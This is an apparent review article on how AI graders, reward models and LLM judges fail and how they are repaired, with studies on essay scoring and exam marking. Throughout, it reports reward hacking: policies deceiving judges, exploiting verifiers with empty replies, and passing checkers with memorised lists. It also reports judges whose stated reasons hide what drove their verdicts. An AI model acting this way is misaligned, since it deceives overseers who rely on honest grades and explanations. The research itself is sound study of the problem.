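In one example, a user wants advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, telling people to play their game in advance. The experts preferred response B. They noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 made three of the experts' four points and scored 75%. o3-mini scored zero. It praised B's emojis and clear labels, and credited B for saying its advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either response.

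Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models from 2024 and 2025, and the best reached a consistency of only about 0.4. o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar verdict accuracy, but Flash's consistency was much lower.

The researchers call this pattern, in which a grader gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons, "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue different goals later. The experiment doesn't test for that kind of intent, and o3-mini's praise for emojis doesn't suggest any.

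The 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how an individual expert would score. The human list often merges comments from several people. In a published example about Margaret Thatcher, three experts commented on the same pair. One made two of the three points on the merged list and the others made at most one each, so none would have scored above 67%. A judge also gets no credit for a real flaw that the experts overlooked. Five reasons can cover at most 71% of a seven-point list.

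These problems affect every model, so the comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores. The comparisons also seem fairly stable. Two matching models produced almost identical scores ($R^2 = 0.983$), and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 pairs of creative writing marked by other people (rank correlation 0.85). The matching models might still share a mistake, such as rejecting a valid paraphrase.

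### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A judge may give the same reasons as the experts but decide on other grounds. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested this by labelling one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapping the labels. Since the answers stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict had to come from the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both favoured whichever answer had the newer date, and both favoured answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written. Their explanations never mentioned the labels and cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

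*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found much the same with six judges. Four of the six never acknowledged the date label when grading a set of everyday explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes similar results outside grading, in which models used hints to answer questions but didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

These explanations are incomplete, but they may be partly true. Clarity may have decided most comparisons, with the label deciding only the close ones. Even so, an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the labels' influence.

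Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a judge can produce the experts' reasons, not whether those reasons affect its choice. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a grader only on the quality of its reasons, its verdicts began to contradict those reasons. A more direct test of whether reasons affect the choice would be to fix the flaw that a judge cites and have it compare the responses again. If o3 rejected response A partly because the product's name was missing, adding the name should make o3 less confident in B.

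### What correlations in scores can show

Many reward models output only a number, so auditors have to infer their preferences from the scores. In an early audit, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label chat responses for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted a regression to a reward model's scores. For response $j$ to prompt $i$,

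$$r_{ij} = \alpha_i + \sum_f \beta_f\, x_{ijf} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $x_{ijf}$ is 1 if the response has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt have in common, and $\beta_f$ estimates how many points the feature adds if the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of responses chosen for helpfulness and harmlessness. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training evidently changed the scores in the intended direction, but in 26% of pairs the trained model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo's labels also often differed from the human choices on those pairs, so some of the 26% probably reflects noisy human labels.

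The coefficient of 0.81 doesn't establish that eloquence raises the score. Suppose a grader gives a sound solution 2.20 points more than a flawed one and ignores polish. Suppose also that 90% of polished solutions are sound, compared with 10% of plain ones. If nobody labels soundness, the regression gives polish a coefficient of

$$0.9 \times 2.20 - 0.1 \times 2.20 = 1.76,$$

although adding polish to a solution would not change its score at all. Labelling soundness would solve the problem in this example. In real text, the auditor has to think of every relevant feature and label it accurately, and correctness is one of the hardest to label.

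The same difficulty affects graders with several named scores. ArmoRM, an open reward model, produces 19 scores and combines them into one reward. On 1,600 chat responses, its scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94. The "correctness" score may mostly measure how appealing a response is, but two perfectly accurate scores would also be strongly correlated, because correct chat answers are usually more helpful. The chat data contain too few responses in which the two qualities conflict to tell these explanations apart. Examples would be a correct solution that is no use to the person asking, or a friendly and detailed one that is wrong.

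Correlations are still useful for choosing what to test. A strong association between eloquence and reward is a good reason to rewrite some responses more plainly and score them again.

### Automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automate both suggesting possible biases and testing them. A language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and suggests features that the reward model might favour. Another model adds or removes each feature with as few other edits as possible, and the reward model scores both versions. A separate LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same versions. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers it and the judge does not. The system then generates variations on the most promising features and tests them in the same way.

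The researchers applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 92.8% on *RM-Bench*. The search produced 17 candidate biases across 20 topics, and 10 passed the final test on new prompts.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. The search found it indirectly. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeated words by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. Few readers would call triple spacing polished, so a grader can respond to presentation without sharing human taste in it.

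Another candidate led the researchers to test false details directly. On questions about invented events, adding specific but false information raised the reward by 2.52 on average, though this change in content should have lowered it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that lead implies that a human would prefer the false version 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. The reward model appears to favour specific detail even when it is made up, at least on questions where the right answer is that the event never happened.

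The researchers also measured the effects of some ordinary formatting. The table shows the average change in reward when a response has each feature.

| Feature | Mixed prompts | Requests for how-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emojis | −2.20 | −1.48 |

This grader strongly prefers lists in how-to guides but doesn't reward decoration in general. The preference may be reasonable, since numbered steps are easier to follow. An average over mixed prompts would have hidden the preference.

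The method can find only preferences on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favour confident prose, the search discards it as a candidate, although that bias may matter most for marking. The topics were also mostly conversational. The one closest to marking solutions was Python debugging, and neither of its two candidates passed the final test.

### Rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices

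*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tries to describe a reward model's preferences as a whole. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and an LLM judge applies each one to pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge's preference probabilities closest to the reward model's.

Researchers recovered rubrics for two reward models, one trained on the preferences of general users and the other on those of experts familiar with OpenAI's policies. In the general users' rubric, accuracy came fourth, after relevance, concrete output and helpfulness. Concrete output was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy came second in the experts' rubric, which also penalised invented specifics. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't purely reflect a difference in preferences.

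A third reward model compared web pages with the same content and different designs. It preferred a well laid-out page with broken buttons, and its recovered rubric gave usability and reliability less weight than content and appearance. This preference for looks over function largely reflects the training data, because the human raters had compared the pages' aesthetics.

For the general users' reward model, the judge using the rubric matched about 76% of the choices on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The rubric is a useful summary, but it leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the reward model applies the rubric's criteria, since other criteria might fit the choices equally well. Pairs in which one response is more accurate and the other gives more concrete output would test whether the phrase about minor inaccuracies describes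 the reward model correctly.

### Scoring every one-token reply

All these audits depend on which responses the researchers sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided sampling by restricting replies to a single token. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

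The models disagreed considerably. One gave its top score to "LOVE", while another from the same developer gave its top score to "freedom". The first model gave its lowest scores mainly to words for violence and abuse, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers think this happened because such words often appear in rejected training responses. The ten models tended to overvalue common tokens.

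The published scores also include the same word in capitals and in lower case, which tests form almost on its own. The model that ranked "freedom" first gave 3.25 to "LOVE" and 2.28 to "love", a gap of 0.97, while the other model's gap was only 0.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.97 implies that about 72% of people would prefer the capitals. Capitals do add emphasis, but that is a large difference for two answers with the same meaning. One-word replies contain no reasoning, so they can't show whether such preferences would outweigh a mistake in a longer solution.

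### Activations inside graders

A few recent studies look for separate traces of style and quality in a judge's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a response. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added cues that should not affect a score. A note saying that 87% of reviewers had found a response unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a 1-to-10 scale. A note saying that 92% had found it helpful also lowered them, by 0.46, so part of the larger drop may come from adding any such note.

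For three open judges, the researchers then estimated the direction in which a cue shifts the activations. Adding that shift to the activations for a clean response lowered its score as if the cue were present, and subtracting it from the activations for a marked-down response brought the score back near its original level. Random shifts of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. These interventions show that the shift is enough to change a score, but Xu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show the judge normally relies on it. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a related approach on reward models, identifying internal features that respond to formatting and suppressing them without retraining.

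Other researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes to predict which verdicts would change if the two answers swapped places. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used probes to check whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information needed for the right one. They tested 50 open judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the more attractive answer is the worse one.

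| What makes the choice on LLMBar | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 45.6% |
| A rule learned from length alone | 80% |
| A probe of the activations | 84.6% |
| The same probe, after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| The same control with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe's 84.6% score overstates how much the judges encode about quality. The probe is trained on LLMBar's human labels, which usually favour the shorter answer, so much of its success could come from length. The 68.6% is a better estimate because the researchers first removed what they could predict from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. That score is still well above chance, though some of it could come from style that the nine features don't capture, such as a confident tone.

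Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between information a probe can read, activations that change the verdict when edited, and information the judge used. They have evidence only for the first two. In one intervention, removing the direction associated with length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Agreement with human labels did not improve, so reducing a judge's response to form evidently doesn't make it better at recognising quality.

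The probes also added almost nothing on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are plausible. They agreed with the labels at most 54.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the judges' own order-averaged verdicts. Judges may make errors of this kind because they never identified the correct answer, although a more powerful probe might still find a signal that these simple ones missed.

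## Experiments in retraining and redesigning graders

Repairing a grader can help researchers locate the cause of a fault. If they change only the grader's training data and the fault disappears, the data were probably part of the cause. However, a fixed test can exaggerate a repair's success, because the grader may learn to reject the tested inputs while still accepting others. A more demanding check is to optimise against the repaired grader again, either by training a policy against it or by using best-of-N selection to search for responses that it overrates.

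### Labelling empty openings as wrong

Zhao and colleagues tried to repair the judges that accepted near-empty replies. They started with 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge, and added 20,000 examples of their own. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as wrong. A typical example contains only a plan to find the mode, median and average. None of the ten test replies were among the added examples. Zhao and colleagues call the resulting judges Master-RMs.

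| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| 7B, original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM 7B, all 180,000 examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM 32B, all 180,000 examples | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

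Most of the improvement came before the 20,000 additions. With only the original examples, the average rate fell from 12.6% to 1.1%, although a different prompt may explain part of that drop. Qwen2.5-72B labelled those examples, and it accepts two thirds of near-empty replies. The new judge did not inherit this fault, presumably because the examples were ordinary answers, which the larger model grades well. The additions helped mainly on the NaturalReasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The rate on the three mathematics sets was already 0.1% or lower.

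The additions may have trained the judge only to output NO when a reply contains no final answer. That rule is correct for this task and more general than a list of banned phrases, since the judge also rejects lone punctuation marks. But it doesn't help with a reply that contains a wrong answer. On VerifyBench, a public test of judges given reference answers, the additions changed the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 95.0% to 94.5%, and on the harder version from 82.5% to 84.4%. These small changes in opposite directions are weak evidence of better checking. A more informative test would use long solutions with the final answer removed, or with a closing sentence claiming that everything has been verified. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against a Master-RM.

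Training a judge on graded answers doesn't always make it safer. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited the more accurate verifier. That verifier accepted "Thought process:" as an answer on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the model it was built from.

They also tested a narrow patch. In two runs, they made the judge reject the pattern the policy had exploited, then trained the policy again. The patch delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policy then exploited a different pattern. They had deliberately taught this policy several such patterns, so an ordinary policy might have taken longer to find another. In the same experiments, no policy exploited xVerify, which rejects nearly all empty replies. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which classifies an answer directly without first writing out an assessment. *From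 Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found discriminative verifiers more robust, both in fixed tests and during reinforcement learning.

Another option is to keep repairing the judge while the policy trains. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, so a new trick by the policy can become training data for the judge. Stronger judges and longer joint training both improved the policy. The policy keeps optimising against the judge as the judge is updated, so the repair is tested throughout training. However, some of the gains came on tasks whose answers are numbers or formulas, which leave little room for style, so those gains don't show how the method would handle a polished but faulty proof.

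### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang, Liu and colleagues changed the training reward instead of adding examples of a particular fault. They trained judges by reinforcement learning on expert comparisons, using the reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the judge prefers the same response as the experts and 0 otherwise. The second is average precision, which is high when the judge lists all the experts' reasons and puts them near the top. If the experts gave two reasons, a judge that lists them first and third gets $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$, while one that lists them fourth and fifth gets $(1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.33$. Because the factors are multiplied, the score is 0 when the verdict is wrong, even if the reasons are good.

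| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The average gain is about 5 points. Both versions of each judge used the same training procedure, so the difference can be attributed to the reward. The larger judge gained mostly on code, chat and general knowledge. It did not improve at mathematics, where it scored 95.5% on *RM-Bench*, compared with 95.9% for verdict-only training, and 82.1% on JudgeBench with either reward.

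Training a judge only on verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a judge also gives, fell from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.37. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The two methods earned almost the same reward for verdicts during training. This is direct evidence of underspecification, because verdict labels alone could not distinguish a judge that cites evidence from one that offers generic praise.

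The improvement in reasons carried over only partly to a new subject, creative writing. Consistency there fell from 0.24 to 0.17 after training on verdicts alone. Training on both verdicts and reasons prevented this decline but barely raised consistency above its starting point, to 0.25.

Wang, Liu and colleagues did test this repair under renewed optimisation by training a policy with each judge. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares responses, the policy trained with the improved judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

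### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. If $s$ is the human score, the model minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The first term, which ties the scores to human judgements, is needed because a model could satisfy the second by giving every response the same score. With $\alpha = 10$, the results on RewardBench before and after reWordBench's edits were as follows.

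| Test questions | Standard model | Consistency-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On hard chat questions, consistency training reduced the accuracy drop caused by the edits from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of that reduction comes from higher accuracy on edited text, and the rest from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety questions, the consistency-trained model was less accurate on both original and edited text, so its smaller drop is not an improvement.

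In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as extra training examples with the original scores. Accuracy on edited hard chat questions rose by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the consistency term, so the objective mattered more than the extra text. Surprisingly, the drop caused by paraphrasing barely changed on hard chat questions (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on mathematics and code (from 4.9 to 5.5). Most of the benefit there came from edits that the model had never trained on, so the training seems to have reduced a broader sensitivity to irrelevant text.

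The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-64 selection and for one round of training a policy on the selected responses. LLM judges preferred the responses obtained with the consistency-trained model to those obtained with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Best-of-64 selection does search for responses that the reward model overrates, but much less intensively than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning would.

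### Pairs that separate quality from style

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Crome, that teaches a grader which qualities of a response to reward, in addition to which to ignore, as consistency training does. A language model identifies qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The grader learns to prefer the better version.

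Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, it could place the sound, polished solution to the jacket problem and the flawed, plain one under a question about the length of a rope. Neither answers the question, so the polished one should not score higher. In the additive model from the earlier worked example, soundness would add nothing to either score here, and a tie would force the weight on polish, $b$, to zero. A real grader could instead learn to ignore polish only when a solution is irrelevant, so the method has to be tested on relevant solutions too.

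With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, standard training scored 81.2% on RewardBench, an earlier augmentation method called RRM scored 82.5%, and Crome scored 87.8%. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit in a reconstruction of reWordBench, though its accuracy there was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. Most of Crome's advantage on edited text therefore comes from its higher general accuracy, with a little from its slightly smaller drop. Training with the quality pairs alone worked less well than any version that also included ties, which suggests that both contribute.

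Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N selection but not with reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Crome's choices beat those of the standard reward model 28.1% to 13.9% with four candidates and 44.8% to 21.9% with 32, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won about 67% of the time in both cases, so its advantage held but did not grow with more candidates.

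### Rubrics

A rubric breaks an overall judgement into separate criteria, each with its own weight. In the common form that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. This should make it harder to reward a vague impression of quality. A rubric can still fail if the judge applies a criterion wrongly or the rubric leaves something out. For instance, a solution that gives both 66 and 68 as the jacket's price satisfies the criterion "States that the buyer pays 66 dollars".

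*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two problems by applying the rubric with stronger judges, which reduced mistakes on individual criteria but did not stop the hacking. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Criteria that reward the presence of a statement made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The policy learned to write longer answers with many claims, which met more of these criteria without being more accurate. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so human readers would better test which answers were worse.

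*Rubric Dropout* tries to reduce reward hacking by removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises exactly the same rubric twice. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family checks whether the training judge is overrating the policy. Dropping criteria can't fix a gap in the full rubric, such as the lack of any penalty for false claims. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such repairs under controlled conditions by giving the judge a known bias and observing when the policy begins to exploit it.

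### Judges that reason at length

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning modelled on the larger model's. The researchers trained policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

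Every policy trained with a judge that scored responses without reasoning first eventually hacked it. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking. Rubrics didn't prevent it either, although a 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed very closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement). An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned at length had almost the same agreement (0.893), but policies trained with it got rising scores from gpt-oss-120b. Agreement on ordinary responses therefore did not predict whether policies trained with a judge would score better with gpt-oss-120b.

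When the researchers read the outputs of one high-scoring policy, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

Reasoning at length therefore made the small judges imitate gpt-oss-120b more closely, probably including its weaknesses. This depended on training them on the larger model's reasoning, since judges that learned to reason from its scores alone were hacked in the usual way. The result also weakens other evidence from LLM judges, including the Arena-Hard scores for policies trained with the reasons-based reward. Those scores may reflect better writing, but human readers would have to confirm it.

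### Ensembles

If one grader can be fooled, averaging several might help. Write judge $j$'s score for a response $y$ as

$$r_j(y) = q(y) + g(y) + d_j(y),$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $g$ is an error that all the judges share and $d_j$ is an error specific to judge $j$. Averaging shrinks only the last part. Suppose the specific errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.6, and every judge gives polish an undeserved 0.9 points. With nine judges, the standard deviation of the average specific error falls to 0.2, but polish still earns 0.9 points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction, and points out that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error that they all share.

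Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, both in reinforcement learning and when selecting among finished responses. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in later training, as one would expect if separately pretrained models share fewer errors, but neither kind eliminated hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on grade-school mathematics with several evaluators improved at first, but with further training its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, just as with a single evaluator.

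### Exact checkers

The most thorough redesign replaces the learned grader with a program that compares the final answer with a reference, so polish has no direct effect on the grade. Such programs make other mistakes, especially when a correct answer appears in an unexpected format. One called math-verify was right on only 67.0% of VerifyBench, compared with 95.2% for the larger Master-RM. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies get stronger, and recommends combining rules with a model where rules alone miss too many. Developers have used answer checkers widely in reinforcement learning, but these programs ignore the working, so a student whose two mistakes cancelled out would still get full marks.

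A policy can also satisfy an exact checker without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied problems in which a model sees labelled examples and must find a general rule. In an example from *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online demonstration of the method, the intended rule is that plants with purple leaves are toxic. A model can instead list each plant in the examples as toxic or safe. The list gets every example right, so a checker that compares only labels accepts it.

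A stricter checker also runs the same output on a logically equivalent problem, such as one in which the plants have different names, where a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* found the shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3, which had been trained with automatic checkers, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which had not. In controlled training runs, the simple checker produced the shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it. This is unusually clear evidence that the choice of checker caused the behaviour, because the models were trained again after the checker was changed.

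Program tests have similar gaps. A checker that runs only tests the policy can see may reward code that doesn't implement the intended function, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* searches for faults in the checker before training starts.

### Formal proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean can check the reasoning as well as the answer. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Confident wording in the comments has no effect on this check. The system around the kernel still has to reject proofs that use Lean's placeholder for missing steps or add new axioms.

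The check doesn't establish that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Someone who misunderstands the jacket problem could formalise it as

$$80 \times (1 - 0.25 + 0.10) = 68.$$

Lean would accept a proof of this equation because it is true, but the translation wrongly adds the tax to the original price instead of the reduced one. Contradictory assumptions cause a worse problem, since any conclusion follows from them. Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead. For natural numbers it defines $3 - 5$ as 0, so a formal statement with subtraction may differ from the textbook version.

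Google DeepMind used formal checking under heavy optimisation when it trained AlphaProof, its system for proving theorems, by reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Because Lean checks the proofs, a person has to check only the translated statements, which are usually far shorter. If a language model writes the translation and an LLM judge approves it, a statement that looks right but misstates the problem may still get through.

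## How automated graders perform on essays, exams, proofs and leaderboards

A grader that overrates text optimised for high scores may still mark ordinary work well. Most students write to answer the question rather than to exploit marking software, so their essays and exam scripts test graders on ordinary work. Studies of such work mostly report how closely a grader agrees with human markers.

### Essay scoring

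Ellis Page, an American education researcher, began Project Essay Grade in the 1960s. Computers of the time couldn't assess the qualities that markers care about, so Page deliberately measured surface features that he hoped would correlate with those qualities, such as essay length and word length. The program then weighted these features by regression so that its scores matched human marks as closely as possible.

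The testing company ETS built a more elaborate scorer, e-rater, and began using it in 1999 on the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring with e-rater V.2*, describe a weighted sum of about a dozen features:

$$\text{score} = w_0 + \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The features include rates of grammatical and spelling errors, word length, how rare the vocabulary is, and how similar it is to that of high-scoring essays on the same topic. They also include the number of discourse elements (such as a thesis, main points and a conclusion) and their average length, which multiplied together give roughly the length of the essay. None of the features depends on whether a claim is true or follows from the one before.

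Even so, Shermis and Hamner compared nine such scorers on eight sets of school essays in 2012 and found that most matched human marks about as closely as human markers matched each other. Les Perelman replied in *When "the State of the Art" Is Counting Words* (2014) that essay length explained much of the agreement. Both findings can be right, because students with more to say in a timed test tend to write more, so length predicts marks.

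The correlation breaks down when someone writes for the scorer. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), ETS researchers invited outsiders to try to mislead e-rater. One entrant wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater scored the result far higher than human readers did. Michael Winerip reported in The New York Times in 2012 that e-rater had given Perelman the top score of 6 for a 716-word essay padded with nonsensical sentences, and a 5 for a well-argued 567-word essay.

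Perelman and a group of students then wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless paragraphs of rare words. Steve Kolowich reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education in 2014 that a BABEL essay on privacy had scored 5.4 out of 6 on the commercial scorer MY Access!, with high marks for "focus and meaning". In 2019, Todd Feathers of Vice submitted two BABEL essays to the practice tool for the GRE, a graduate admission test, and e-rater gave both a 4 out of 6.

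ETS replied that a person also reads every essay in its high-stakes tests, and that e-rater was never designed to check facts. The human reader addresses the worry about admissions, but not whether e-rater itself can judge substance. As part of ETS's work on a fix, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor trained a classifier that separated BABEL essays from real ones very accurately (*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, 2018). The classifier targets one known trick, as the patches to LLM judges do.

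Early neural scorers still had this weakness. In *Evaluation Toolkit for Robustness Testing of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra and colleagues (2022) altered up to a quarter of an essay with material unrelated to its topic, and the scores did not fall. Those scorers were much weaker than the language models of 2026. A current model should easily reject BABEL essays, because it has learned which words plausibly follow which, and BABEL's sentences are implausible throughout. This is a prediction, though, and even a model that rejected every BABEL essay might still miss a bad argument in a fluent one.

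A scorer can correlate highly with human marks and still give full marks to nonsense. Suppose that essays average 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and that a scorer's correlation with examiners is 0.95. If one essay in a thousand is nonsense that deserves 0 but gets 100, the correlation falls only to about 0.93. If the sample contains no such essays, as is likely when students don't know how to fool the scorer, the correlation doesn't fall at all.

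### Handwritten exams

Exams in physics and mathematics are a harder test, because markers give credit for individual steps. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, used the scripts of 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich. Software transcribed the handwriting, and GPT-4 marked each transcript ten times. When GPT-4 compared each part of a problem with a sample solution, a straight-line fit between its exam totals and those of the teaching assistants explained 46% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.46$).

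GPT-4 wrongly failed far more students than it wrongly passed. The published rates imply that the teaching assistants passed 179 students. GPT-4 passed 94, five of them wrongly, and failed 90 who should have passed. Many errors began in transcription, where the software misread subscripts, read crossed-out work as if it still counted, and overlooked or misdescribed diagrams. Consistency between runs did not guarantee accuracy. Some scripts got very low marks on all ten runs because every run used the same bad transcript.

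Kortemeyer and colleagues also found that GPT-4's marks for different steps of a problem were much more strongly correlated than the teaching assistants' marks. They attribute this to GPT-4 grading holistically, with little ability to tell right steps from wrong ones. This is the closest result in the exam studies to marking by general impression. But a garbled transcript could produce some of the same pattern by lowering the marks for every step at once.

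Such errors can cancel out in the total. In one published example, ten GPT-4 runs on a 15-point problem with 22 separately marked items averaged 11.5 points, the same score the teaching assistants gave. But GPT-4 awarded about 2.7 points across five items for which the assistants gave nothing, and withheld almost the same amount on the other items. Scores from individual runs ranged from 5.5 to 14.5.

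In a follow-up on the same exam problems, *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024) tried to find faulty marking criteria from statistical patterns in the AI's marks. Rewriting the suspicious criteria made agreement slightly worse, and copying errors in two other criteria went unnoticed. Kortemeyer and Nöhl suggest that the model compensated for these errors because it also had the problem text. If so, that reflects well on its judgement of physics, but it also means that a teacher can't assume the model is applying the criteria as written.

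Kortemeyer and Nöhl improved $R^2$ more by accepting only the AI's marks that met certain confidence thresholds. This raised $R^2$ to 0.91 while the AI still marked half of the work. To reach 0.96, they had to leave about four fifths of the work to people.

### Newer models on exams

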